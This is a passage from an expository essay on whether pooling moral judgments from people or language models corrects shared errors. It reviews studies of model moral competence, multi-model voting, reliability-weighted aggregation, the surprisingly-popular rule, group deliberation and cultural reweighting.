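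The people gave their own opinions, while the models predicted the average rating. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a person who rates a behaviour's appropriateness is really estimating a shared norm. This is reasonable for etiquette. If singing on a bus is inappropriate only because most people think so, then the average rating is close to the correct answer, and the models did judge better than nearly everyone. The defence would fail for slavery, whose wrongness doesn't depend on what most people think, and it is at best doubtful for a teenager's privacy. Even on etiquette, a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too.

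The models also made some of the same mistakes. People gave reading in church an average rating of 6.4, presumably thinking of hymn books and scripture, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. Claude and Gemini also predicted far too low. Correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so by the formula for the effective number of voices, the four models together were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

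### Learning which annotators to trust

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, avoid treating the majority as correct. They used a dataset in which nearly 700 people had made more than 250,000 annotations of over 100,000 tweets, news extracts and Reddit comments. The annotators had marked which of five moral concerns each text expressed: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, a post that tells people to respect their elders expresses concern for authority. Skorski and Landowska gave the same texts to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

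Their method treats the correct label as unknown and estimates it together with each annotator's reliability. The probability that a text belongs to category k is proportional to

π_k · θ₁ · θ₂ · … · θ_J

where π_k is how common the category is, and each θ is the probability that a given annotator would respond as they did if k were correct. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time say that a text expresses loyalty, and one who is right 90% of the time says that it doesn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of loyalty are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9), or 1 to 4. The method sides with the one reliable annotator against the majority, as Shapley and Grofman's weighted vote would.

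The models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4% of the moral concerns that the method counted as present, while people missed 52.7%. But the models wrongly reported a concern more often, in 16.1% of the texts without one, against 10.1% for people. Averaging the accuracy on texts with and without a given concern gives about 82% for the models and 69% for people. However, DeepSeek and Llama did worse than nearly all of the six trained coders at judging whether a Reddit comment had any moral content.

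The method has no access to the correct labels, so it must infer annotators' reliability from how they agree with one another. This leaves an ambiguity like the one in Goodin and Estlund's 60–40 vote. The annotations would be just as probable if every estimated label were reversed and every annotator rated 80% reliable were really 20% reliable. The method chooses between these two readings by starting with a mild assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong, which is Condorcet's competence condition. It also assumes that annotators err independently once the correct label is fixed. If they tended to make the same mistake, the method could treat that mistake as the correct label and count a model that avoided it as wrong.

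Skorski and Landowska chose posts in which the models had found far more moral content than the annotators, and an independent expert agreed with the models on most of them. Some of these cases are debatable, such as a question about whether France should remove Algeria's "dictator", in which Claude detected concerns about care, fairness and authority. More importantly, recognising that a text appeals to loyalty is a different skill from knowing whether loyalty justifies an act. The study is good evidence that models understand moral language better than most annotators, but it provides little evidence about whether their verdicts are right.

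### Advice that people rate

Other researchers have asked people to rate advice. This partly avoids the circularity of the five-person panel, because a rater can recognise a good argument for a view she didn't hold. But raters may also give high ratings to advice that is well written or that matches what they already think.

Early studies compared models with weak opponents. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by undergraduates without knowing the source. The adults rated GPT-4's higher, but there were only ten pairs of answers. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, attributes the advantage to style. In *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), raters preferred GPT-3.5's justifications in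 difficult moral cases, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others. They were also less likely to agree with a judgment if they thought a machine had made it, though that belief has no bearing on the judgment's quality.

In Dillion and colleagues' study of 50 dilemmas, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's. The Decoder reports that the two scored about the same on nuance. In an earlier experiment by the same team, raters also preferred GPT's moral explanations to those of other participants, though by small margins.

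Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, give the full results of the other comparison with Appiah. They chose 20 dilemmas from his column and showed GPT-4 one sample of his writing, which reduced differences in style. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and 17 experts (academics and clergy). When raters scored each answer separately, GPT-4's averaged 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale of usefulness, a difference that was not significant. When raters had to choose between the two answers, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The online group picked it 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the students 51.3%, and only the online group's figure differed clearly from an even split.

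The experts' ratings are the most informative, because people who have spent years on ethical questions are less likely to mistake fluency for insight. But only eleven experts made direct choices, too few to detect a modest difference in either direction. The raters also judged whether advice was useful, which is not quite the same as whether it was correct. Someone may find advice useful because it is clear and kind and recommends what she was already inclined to do. Terwiesch himself told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can convince people that its ethical advice is good.

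A second experiment, with 642 people, showed how much the source of advice matters. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% preferred to get it from a human expert. Among those who read both answers, the human's was preferred by 53.2% of those who knew which was which and 46.3% of those who didn't. Readers therefore found GPT-4's advice about as attractive as a respected philosopher's. That is impressive for a 2023 model, but the result is compatible with both sharing their readers' mistakes.

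A model might also help by finding a way out of a dilemma. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared alternatives written by people with alternatives written by three models in 100 cases. Some alternatives were compromises, and others reframed the problem. Overall, the human compromises won 29.3% of their comparisons and the human reframings won 23.7%, where 50% would be a tie. People's best result was 43%, for the practicality of their reframings. This is a different advantage from the one jury theorems describe. A mother choosing between reading her son's messages and doing nothing may benefit more from a suggestion about how to talk to him than from a more accurate vote on the two options.

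### Judging the reasons

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that researchers should stop scoring models mainly by their verdicts. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid online workers or experts. Only ten checked whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within the range thoughtful people could accept, and only three tested whether a model recognized when it needed more information.

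They also object on philosophical grounds that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. Combining their opinions into one answer therefore requires choosing a method, and different methods produce different answers. The combined answers can contradict one another, as the majority verdicts of Anna, Ben and Carla did. Snoswell and colleagues propose holding a model to the standards we apply to other people in a diverse society. They think it should avoid clearly unreasonable verdicts, give adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike and make only understandable mistakes. They also want researchers to check that the stated reasons produce the verdict, which none of the 69 papers did.

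They also object that test cases already pick out the facts that matter. In a typical case, a mother suspects her son is buying drugs and asks whether she may read his messages. In real life she might send a long, rambling message about his exams, a broken phone, his new friends and some missing money, and the adviser would have to notice the missing money. Snoswell and colleagues call this ability moral sensitivity, and they count only one paper that tested it on a raw stream of information.

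The proposal avoids majority voting, but someone must decide which verdicts are clearly unreasonable. In South Carolina in 1860, the people with the power to decide would have said that about abolition. Judging reasons is still an improvement, because an evaluator can notice that an argument has a false premise or ignores a victim without counting how many people accept its conclusion.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) splits moral competence into five tasks: finding the relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons for them, reaching a conclusion and spotting missing information. In the first experiment, six models and some members of the public answered 12 published cases, and 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any task. The estimates imply that GPT-4o's answer would beat the human one about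 58% of the time on finding the relevant features.

The second experiment used 12 new cases with irrelevant details mixed in and loaded words such as "steal" removed. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at finding the relevant features. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would beat the human answer about 41% of the time. The other three did about as well as the public, so the reversal was modest. The researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each case. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive, and it means that the models that did worse in the second lost to people's better answers rather than typical ones.

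Moral philosophers answered the new cases too, and the assessors rated their answers no higher than the public's on any of the five tasks. Training in philosophy may not help with such cases. Or the assessors, who were members of the public themselves, may have been unable to recognise what the philosophers did better, in which case the experiment could not have detected a model with unusual moral insight either.

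The most recent tests are more favourable to models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), which shares an author, Lazar, with the two sceptical papers, re-examined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Strong models had covered only about 60% to 75% of these points in free-form answers. When Zhu and Lazar instead gave models the philosophers' own task of writing the lists, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points on 100 cases. The scores measure coverage of considerations, so a model cannot do well merely by knowing which verdict is popular.

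The models and the philosophers also each made points that the other left out, and the models made more than twice as many of these. Many of the models' extra points were advice on good reasoning, such as separating facts from assumptions. On consequences, harms and benefits, the two sides were about equal, with 917 points unique to the philosophers and 878 unique to the models. The models' larger total is therefore weaker evidence of moral insight than it seems.

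Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' criteria required one particular line of argument, although MoReBench's instructions forbid such criteria. GPT-5.4 rewrote 44% of the criteria to be more general, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking its work, and the average score for free-form answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The original scores probably understated the models' ability. But letting models revise the marking scheme is risky, and the revised test barely separates strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either small models reason about morality nearly as well as large ones, or the criteria are now so general that any competent essay meets them.

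The philosophers also did not write free-form answers of their own. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is worse than, equal to or better than a human expert's. A fairly simple experiment would allow this comparison. Philosophers and members of the public would analyse the same cases as the models, and judges who did not know the source of each answer would mark them all using criteria that neither the participants nor the models had written.

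## Whether better ways of pooling can correct the majority

A simple majority vote cancels the errors that vary from person to person and keeps the ones that most people share. It also leaves out much of what voters could provide, such as their record on similar questions, their reasons, and their guesses about what everyone else will say. Most procedures designed to use this information only reduce random error more efficiently, but some can overrule a majority that is wrong.

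### Asking several models

The woman with the teenage son could ask several chatbots her question and follow the majority, without knowing which is best. The majority will improve on a single chatbot only if the chatbots make different mistakes, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that they mostly make the same ones.

Kohli gave nine models from seven companies four sets of 1,000 questions, none of them about morality. In two sets, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In another, they chose the more likely explanation of some events, and in the last they picked the better of two answers to a request. The table compares the panel's majority with the best single model and with Kohli's estimate for nine independent models of the same accuracy.

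| Task | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Nine independent models (estimate) | Effective number of voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Better answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On the first set, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of voices, a panel of any size with that correlation is worth at most 2.6 independent models. All nine models got the same 51 of the 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of shared misses would have been less than one.

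Mixing models from different companies did little to help. The two models whose errors were most alike came from Anthropic and Google. The effective number of independent voices fell to 1.93 when Kohli kept only the best model from each company, and to 1.94 when all nine models were asked to reason step by step. Panels of ten people who judged the same sentences were equivalent to between four and six independent voices.

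For the first three tasks, Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the last task had a fixed answer key, and the models' errors were at least as correlated there. Kohli also cites a study of more than 350 models by Elliot Kim and colleagues, in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some tests. Models might be more independent on moral questions, but that would be surprising, because their developers train them to be cautious about such questions in similar ways.

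Unanimity is weaker evidence when models tend to make the same mistakes. All nine models agreed on 319 questions in the first set, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent models. Requiring a larger majority, such as the 70% that kept beliefs consistent in Pettit's argument, would therefore not remove shared mistakes.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers would disagree. If twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two of them will dissent about 61% of the time. If fourteen advisers are each right 70% of the time, a split with at least two on each side is as likely as a correct majority. Disagreement is therefore normal among independent advisers. If the woman asks twenty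 chatbots a hard question and they all give the same answer, she should suspect that they learned it from the same source.

### Giving better judges more weight

A vote can also count for more when it comes from a better judge. The right weights follow from the margin formula, in which each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by p/(1 − p). When judges differ in competence, each has a different multiplier. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a judge with competence p should have the weight

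w = ln(p/(1 − p))

and the pool should choose the answer with the larger total. A judge who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five judges of the second kind add up to 2.03, so the one at 0.9 outvotes them. It is a close call, since the odds are only 9 to 7.6 in her favour, or 54%, and a sixth opponent would tip the balance. A judge at 0.5 has no weight at all. A judge at 0.4 has a negative weight, because his support for an answer is evidence against it.

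*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no rule is right more often than the weighted vote when judges are independent and the answers begin equally likely. The weighted vote also beats the best single judge unless that judge's weight at least equals the others' combined. In the paper's simulation of four judges with competence 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a simple majority was right 85.1% of the time, the best judge 90.3% and the weighted vote 91.4%. The gain over the best judge is small because the weighted vote overrules that judge only when all three others disagree.

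Weighting votes can correct a majority's error if some people don't share it and we know who they are. If a fifth of writers always see the right answer but are outvoted, anyone who could identify them would only have to follow their answers. In the 70/30 example, everyone has the same competence on any given question, so all the weights are equal and the weighted vote is a majority vote. On the misleading questions the correct weights would be negative, but nobody knows which questions those are.

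The procedure requires a measure of each judge's competence, which is easy to get for weather forecasters but hard to get for moral advisers. A hospital could score its clinical ethicists on past cases only if it already knew the right answers to those cases. Scoring them against other people's opinions would bring back the proxy standard, along with any mistake most people make.

### Working out who is reliable from agreement alone

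It is possible, surprisingly, to estimate competence without knowing a single correct answer. Two independent judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Double that probability, subtract one, and call the result c₁₂. A little algebra shows that

c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

and the same holds for every other pair. With three judges, we can then solve for each one's competence:

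(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose Anna agrees with Ben on 66% of questions and with Carla on 58%, while Ben and Carla agree on 54%. The three values of c are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, so the right-hand side for Anna is 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, which makes her competence 0.9. The same steps give 0.7 for Ben and 0.6 for Carla. The negative square root would make Anna's competence 0.1, so we also have to assume that people judge better than chance, as Skorski and Landowska did with their annotators.

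The calculation goes wrong if the judges aren't independent. Suppose Ben and Carla now take all their opinions from the same preacher, so they always agree, and they are right 60% of the time. Anna thinks for herself and is right 80% of the time, so she agrees with each of them on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of questions. The formula now estimates Anna's competence at 0.56 and Ben's and Carla's at 1. Anyone who used these estimates as weights would ignore the best judge of the three. Similarly, if most people in a town share a prejudice, the few who reject it disagree with nearly everybody, and a method that relies on agreement gives them low competence estimates.

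Tests with language models are consistent with this. Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracy of four models from how often they agreed, and used the estimates as weights. On a large test of academic knowledge, this raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.4%. On the questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer, a simple majority was right 17% of the time and the weighted vote 25%, the same as guessing at random among the four options. Kohli found that a similar method lowered the panel's accuracy on the first set of sentence pairs from 72.0% to 70.7%. Even weights based on the models' true accuracy raised it only to 72.2%.

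*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to moral judgment, using 42,501 disputes from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. Four or five models scored how acceptable the conduct in each dispute was, from 0 to 1, under five headings: justice, virtue, duty, overall welfare and common sense. The method assumes that each act is either acceptable or not, and that each model's scores cluster around one value for acceptable acts and a lower value for the rest. The method starts with guesses for these values, uses them to calculate the probability that each act is acceptable, uses the probabilities to improve the guesses, and repeats until the numbers settle.

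This corrects for a model that is merely lenient or severe. GPT-4o mini's scores centred on 0.66 for acceptable acts and 0.42 for unacceptable ones, while GPT-3.5's centred on 0.55 and 0.27. A score of 0.5 from GPT-3.5 is therefore evidence that the act is acceptable, by odds of nearly 3 to 1, while the same score from GPT-4o mini is mild evidence that it isn't. Simple averaging would treat the two scores alike.

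Yuan and colleagues also added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. With simple averaging, the pooled verdict agreed with the fake model more than with any real one, because the fake model's extreme scores outweighed the real models' cautious ones. Their own method almost ignored the fake model, which is an advantage over averaging. But a random answerer is the easiest kind of bad judge to detect because it agrees with nobody, and the method might also discount a thoughtful dissenter who agrees with hardly anybody.

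The difference matters in the next step of their procedure. Llama 2 13B, an older model, agreed least with the pool about duty and welfare, so the researchers adjusted how it represented those two words until it agreed more. They aim for coherence among models and do not claim to find the correct answer, and this outlier was a weak model that may well have misunderstood the terms. But in a pool of American writers from the 1840s, the outliers would have been abolitionists, and a similar adjustment would have moved them toward the majority. The method at least did not create a false consensus when the pool consisted of four Llama models that agreed on little. There, the same adjustment made the weakest model agree even less.

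### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can side with the minority without anyone knowing who the good judges are. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that is more common than people predicted. For example, many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is the state's best-known city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect most others to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for "Philadelphia" is therefore too high, and "Harrisburg" is the surprisingly popular answer even if most people get it wrong. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, who extend the rule to rankings in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), note that it provably finds the truth even when the experts are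 a minority.

Suppose 65% of people call a profitable practice permissible, but on average they expected 75% to say so. "Wrong" then gets 35% of the votes against a predicted 25%, so the rule selects it.

To see why this might be reasonable, suppose everyone knows how the practice's profits affect opinion: 85% of people would call it permissible if it were, and 65% would still call it permissible if it were wrong. Nobody knows whether it is permissible, and at the start both possibilities seem equally likely. Someone who finds the practice permissible takes her own reaction as slight evidence that it is, and expects 76% to agree with her. Someone who finds it wrong expects 71% to call it permissible. The average prediction is therefore about 74.5% if the practice is wrong and about 75.5% if it is permissible. Because people who are unsure which case is real always predict a figure between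 65% and 85%, the actual vote falls below the average prediction if the practice is wrong and above it if the practice is permissible.

This procedure can remove shared error as well as random error, because people's predictions already allow for the common cause. But it works only under three demanding conditions. People must be at least somewhat more likely to call a practice wrong when it is wrong than when it isn't, they must understand how opinion would look in each case, and most of them must answer honestly. The second condition is the hardest to meet in morals. People in a slave society did not think, "65% of us would approve of this even if it were wrong." If they had seen that clearly, many would have stopped trusting their own approval.

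The rule can also favour a view simply because people hide it. Suppose 20% of people privately think it fine to refuse to hire members of some minority, but few of them say so, so everyone else expects the figure to be 10%. In an anonymous survey this prejudice is surprisingly popular, and the rule selects it. The liberals who hid their wish to restrict immigration could likewise have made that opinion surprisingly popular, whether or not it was correct.

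Text from the web does not include the predictions the rule needs, apart from the occasional "unpopular opinion, but". A developer would have to ask people for them, which would be cheap for one question but expensive for thousands. A language model could not make the predictions for people if it were too accurate. The models that Strimling and colleagues tested predicted average ratings better than nearly everyone, and if every prediction were accurate, no answer would be surprisingly popular. The rule works only because people's predictions reflect their uncertainty about the truth.

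Ai and colleagues tried a version of the rule on panels of simulated judges, and it did worse than a simple majority. With the four judges of competence 0.6 to 0.9, it was right 79.9% of the time, and the majority was right 85.1% of the time. Their version estimates the expected votes from how often the judges usually agree, and they assume in their proof that every judge is better than chance and errs independently. Under those conditions there is no shared error to correct, so the result is little evidence of how the rule would do on questions where most people are misled. They also devised an inverse rule, which in effect gives a bonus to judges who usually agree with the rest. It was right 90.5% of the time in the same simulation, but it would give that bonus to the preacher's followers.

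### Letting the judges talk

Discussion brings out the reasons that voting discards. For example, the ten parents who all gave too much weight to one bad argument for reading a child's messages could correct themselves by telling one another what each had seen at home. There is good evidence that discussion helps with factual questions. ScienceAlert reports a study led by Federico Barrera-Lemarchand in which groups that worked through a problem together were more accurate than groups that pooled their first guesses. Experiments on moral questions mostly measure whether people come to agree, because there are no established answers to check against.

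Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, ran their experiment with two live crowds, of 3,288 and 582 people. Participants rated how acceptable four controversial actions were, from 0 to 10, including an abortion after twenty weeks of pregnancy, and said how confident they were. They then formed groups of three, discussed each case for up to two minutes, and wrote down a shared rating if they could agree on one. Afterward, they rated the cases again alone.

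Groups of three agreed more often when the middle member's rating lay about halfway between the other two. If they had settled matters by majority, two people who started close together would have won over the third. Groups were also more likely to agree when the middle member was confident and the member who found the action least acceptable was not. The middle member had the most influence on the shared rating. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays" and think they act as mediators. Discussion did not reliably make people more moderate, since average ratings moved towards an extreme in 41.1% of debates and away from it in 42.5%.

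Mediation is a sensible way to live with disagreement, but whether it leads to the truth depends on whether the truth is near the middle. The middle is a good place to look when people err in both directions. But in a debate between a slave-owner, an abolitionist and someone who wanted slavery to end gradually over fifty years, the person confident in the middle position would have been wrong. A two-minute discussion is also a weak test of deliberation, because it leaves little time for anyone to bring up something new.

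Groups can also reach verdicts that their members don't hold in private. Keshmirian (2021), in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, had people in groups of four or five judge cases in which someone breaks a moral rule for the greater good. In one, a journalist ignores evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because the story would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. The participants rated each case alone, discussed half of them and agreed on a joint rating, then rated all of them alone again. In the first experiment, with 73 people, groups rated the rule-breaking as more acceptable than their members did on average when alone, either before or after the discussion, and the private ratings hardly changed.

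A second experiment, held online with 70 people, gave a similar but weaker result. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 3.87 before discussion, 4.11 in the group and 4.01 afterwards. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Participants were less anxious after the group discussion than after their first private judgments, and Keshmirian suggests that being in a group relieves the stress of endorsing something that breaks a rule. A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, points to another explanation, since it found that groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did and as much weight to moral norms.

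These explanations matter for whether to trust the group. If anxiety about hurting someone is a distraction, people judge better without it, but if it helps them notice that they are about to wrong somebody, the group has lost evidence that its members had. The experiments cannot settle this, but they show that a developer would get different moral opinions to train a model on by collecting the joint verdicts of discussion groups than by polling the same people in private.

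Discussion among language models has even less to offer, because models have little private evidence to share. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in pairs or groups of three for six rounds. All six models they tested became more willing to accept directly harming one person to help several, although GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in groups of three. Copies of one model know the same things, so they could not have learned new facts from one another. Discussion might have brought out considerations that a single answer missed, but the researchers traced the shift to weaker concern for moral rules in some models and greater impartiality in others, rather than to the closer attention to consequences that explains it in people.

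In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five different models 1,000 Moral Machine-style dilemmas. The models first voted separately, then argued for up to five rounds. They were unanimous on 36.4% of the dilemmas before the discussion and 94.7% after it. On a scale where preferences run from −1 to 1, the average gap between the models' preferences and those of people around the world grew from 0.209 to 0.315.

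Most of the change came from models in the minority adopting the majority's view. Other things being equal, the odds that a model would change its vote were about 27 times higher if it had started in the minority. Alibaba's Qwen, which began closest to human preferences, changed its vote in a third of the dilemmas, and its gap from those preferences grew from 0.111 to 0.320. Mild preferences turned into something close to absolute rules, such as always saving humans over animals. On age and gender, where the models disagreed more at first, the discussion brought them slightly closer to human preferences.

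Todorov and colleagues do not say that the final verdicts were morally worse, since matching public opinion is not the same as being right. The pattern is still worrying, because only a minority has the right answer to a misleading question, and discussions in which the minority nearly always gives in will lose that answer. Navajas and colleagues' groups did better in this respect, because people at the two extremes influenced each other when they reached agreement.

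### Giving other cultures more weight

A developer can also give more weight to writers from cultures that publish little online. This requires only a rough idea of where each text comes from and how many people live there. In the example of eleven independent cultures, one of which supplied 42% of the text, weighting the cultures equally would raise the pool's accuracy from 74% to 92%.

Small samples are not much of an obstacle. If 70% of a culture's people favour some answer, a majority in a sample of only 25 independent writers will favour it 98% of the time. But the writers have to be typical of their culture. About a tenth of the Uyghur text that Li and colleagues examined came from government-controlled outlets, so a developer who gave Uyghur text a hundred times more weight would do the same for official opinion. Missionaries, exiles and translators may also have written much of the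 text available in a small language.

The gain comes from having several independent cultures, none of which can outvote the rest combined. With only two, each right 70% of the time, reweighting cannot improve accuracy. If 60% of the text comes from one culture and 40% from the other, the first always wins and the pool is right 70% of the time. Reversing the proportions changes only which culture's mistakes users hear. Equal weights produce a tie whenever the cultures disagree, and breaking ties at random also gives 70%. Adding a third independent culture of the same size and accuracy would raise the figure to 78%. If the third had inherited its views on the matter from the first, through a shared scripture or colonial schools, the figure would stay at 70%.

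Reweighting cultures also cannot correct errors that nearly all of them share. In 1800 hardly any women in the world could vote in national elections, and a balanced sample of the world's published opinion would probably have approved. Giving women's opinions more weight would have been more useful, even though most women lived in the same cultures as the men, because any bias from their self-interest would have favoured the opposite conclusion. Similarly, adults have an interest in concluding that parents may read the teenager's messages, and teenagers in concluding that they may not, so giving both groups equal weight would probably improve the verdict more than adding adults from another country. How much weight to give an interested group is itself a moral question, since burglars have an interest in the law on burglary and few people would give them an equal say in it.

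There is still little evidence from models. Todorov and colleagues cite an experiment by Dayeon Ki and colleagues in which debate among several models improved overall accuracy and fairness between cultures, though a Western bias remained. We would expect this result if the models had learned from mostly the same text, because their debate could then only bring out cultural knowledge they already had.

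It may be better to report the cultures' verdicts separately than to merge them. If two independent cultures, each right 70% of the time, give the same answer, that answer is right with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. If they disagree, each answer is equally likely to be right. A reweighted pool reports one answer in both cases, so a user cannot tell whether the cultures agreed. A chatbot that told the woman where parents in different countries agree and disagree about a teenager's privacy would give her better evidence than any single figure calculated from the same opinions.
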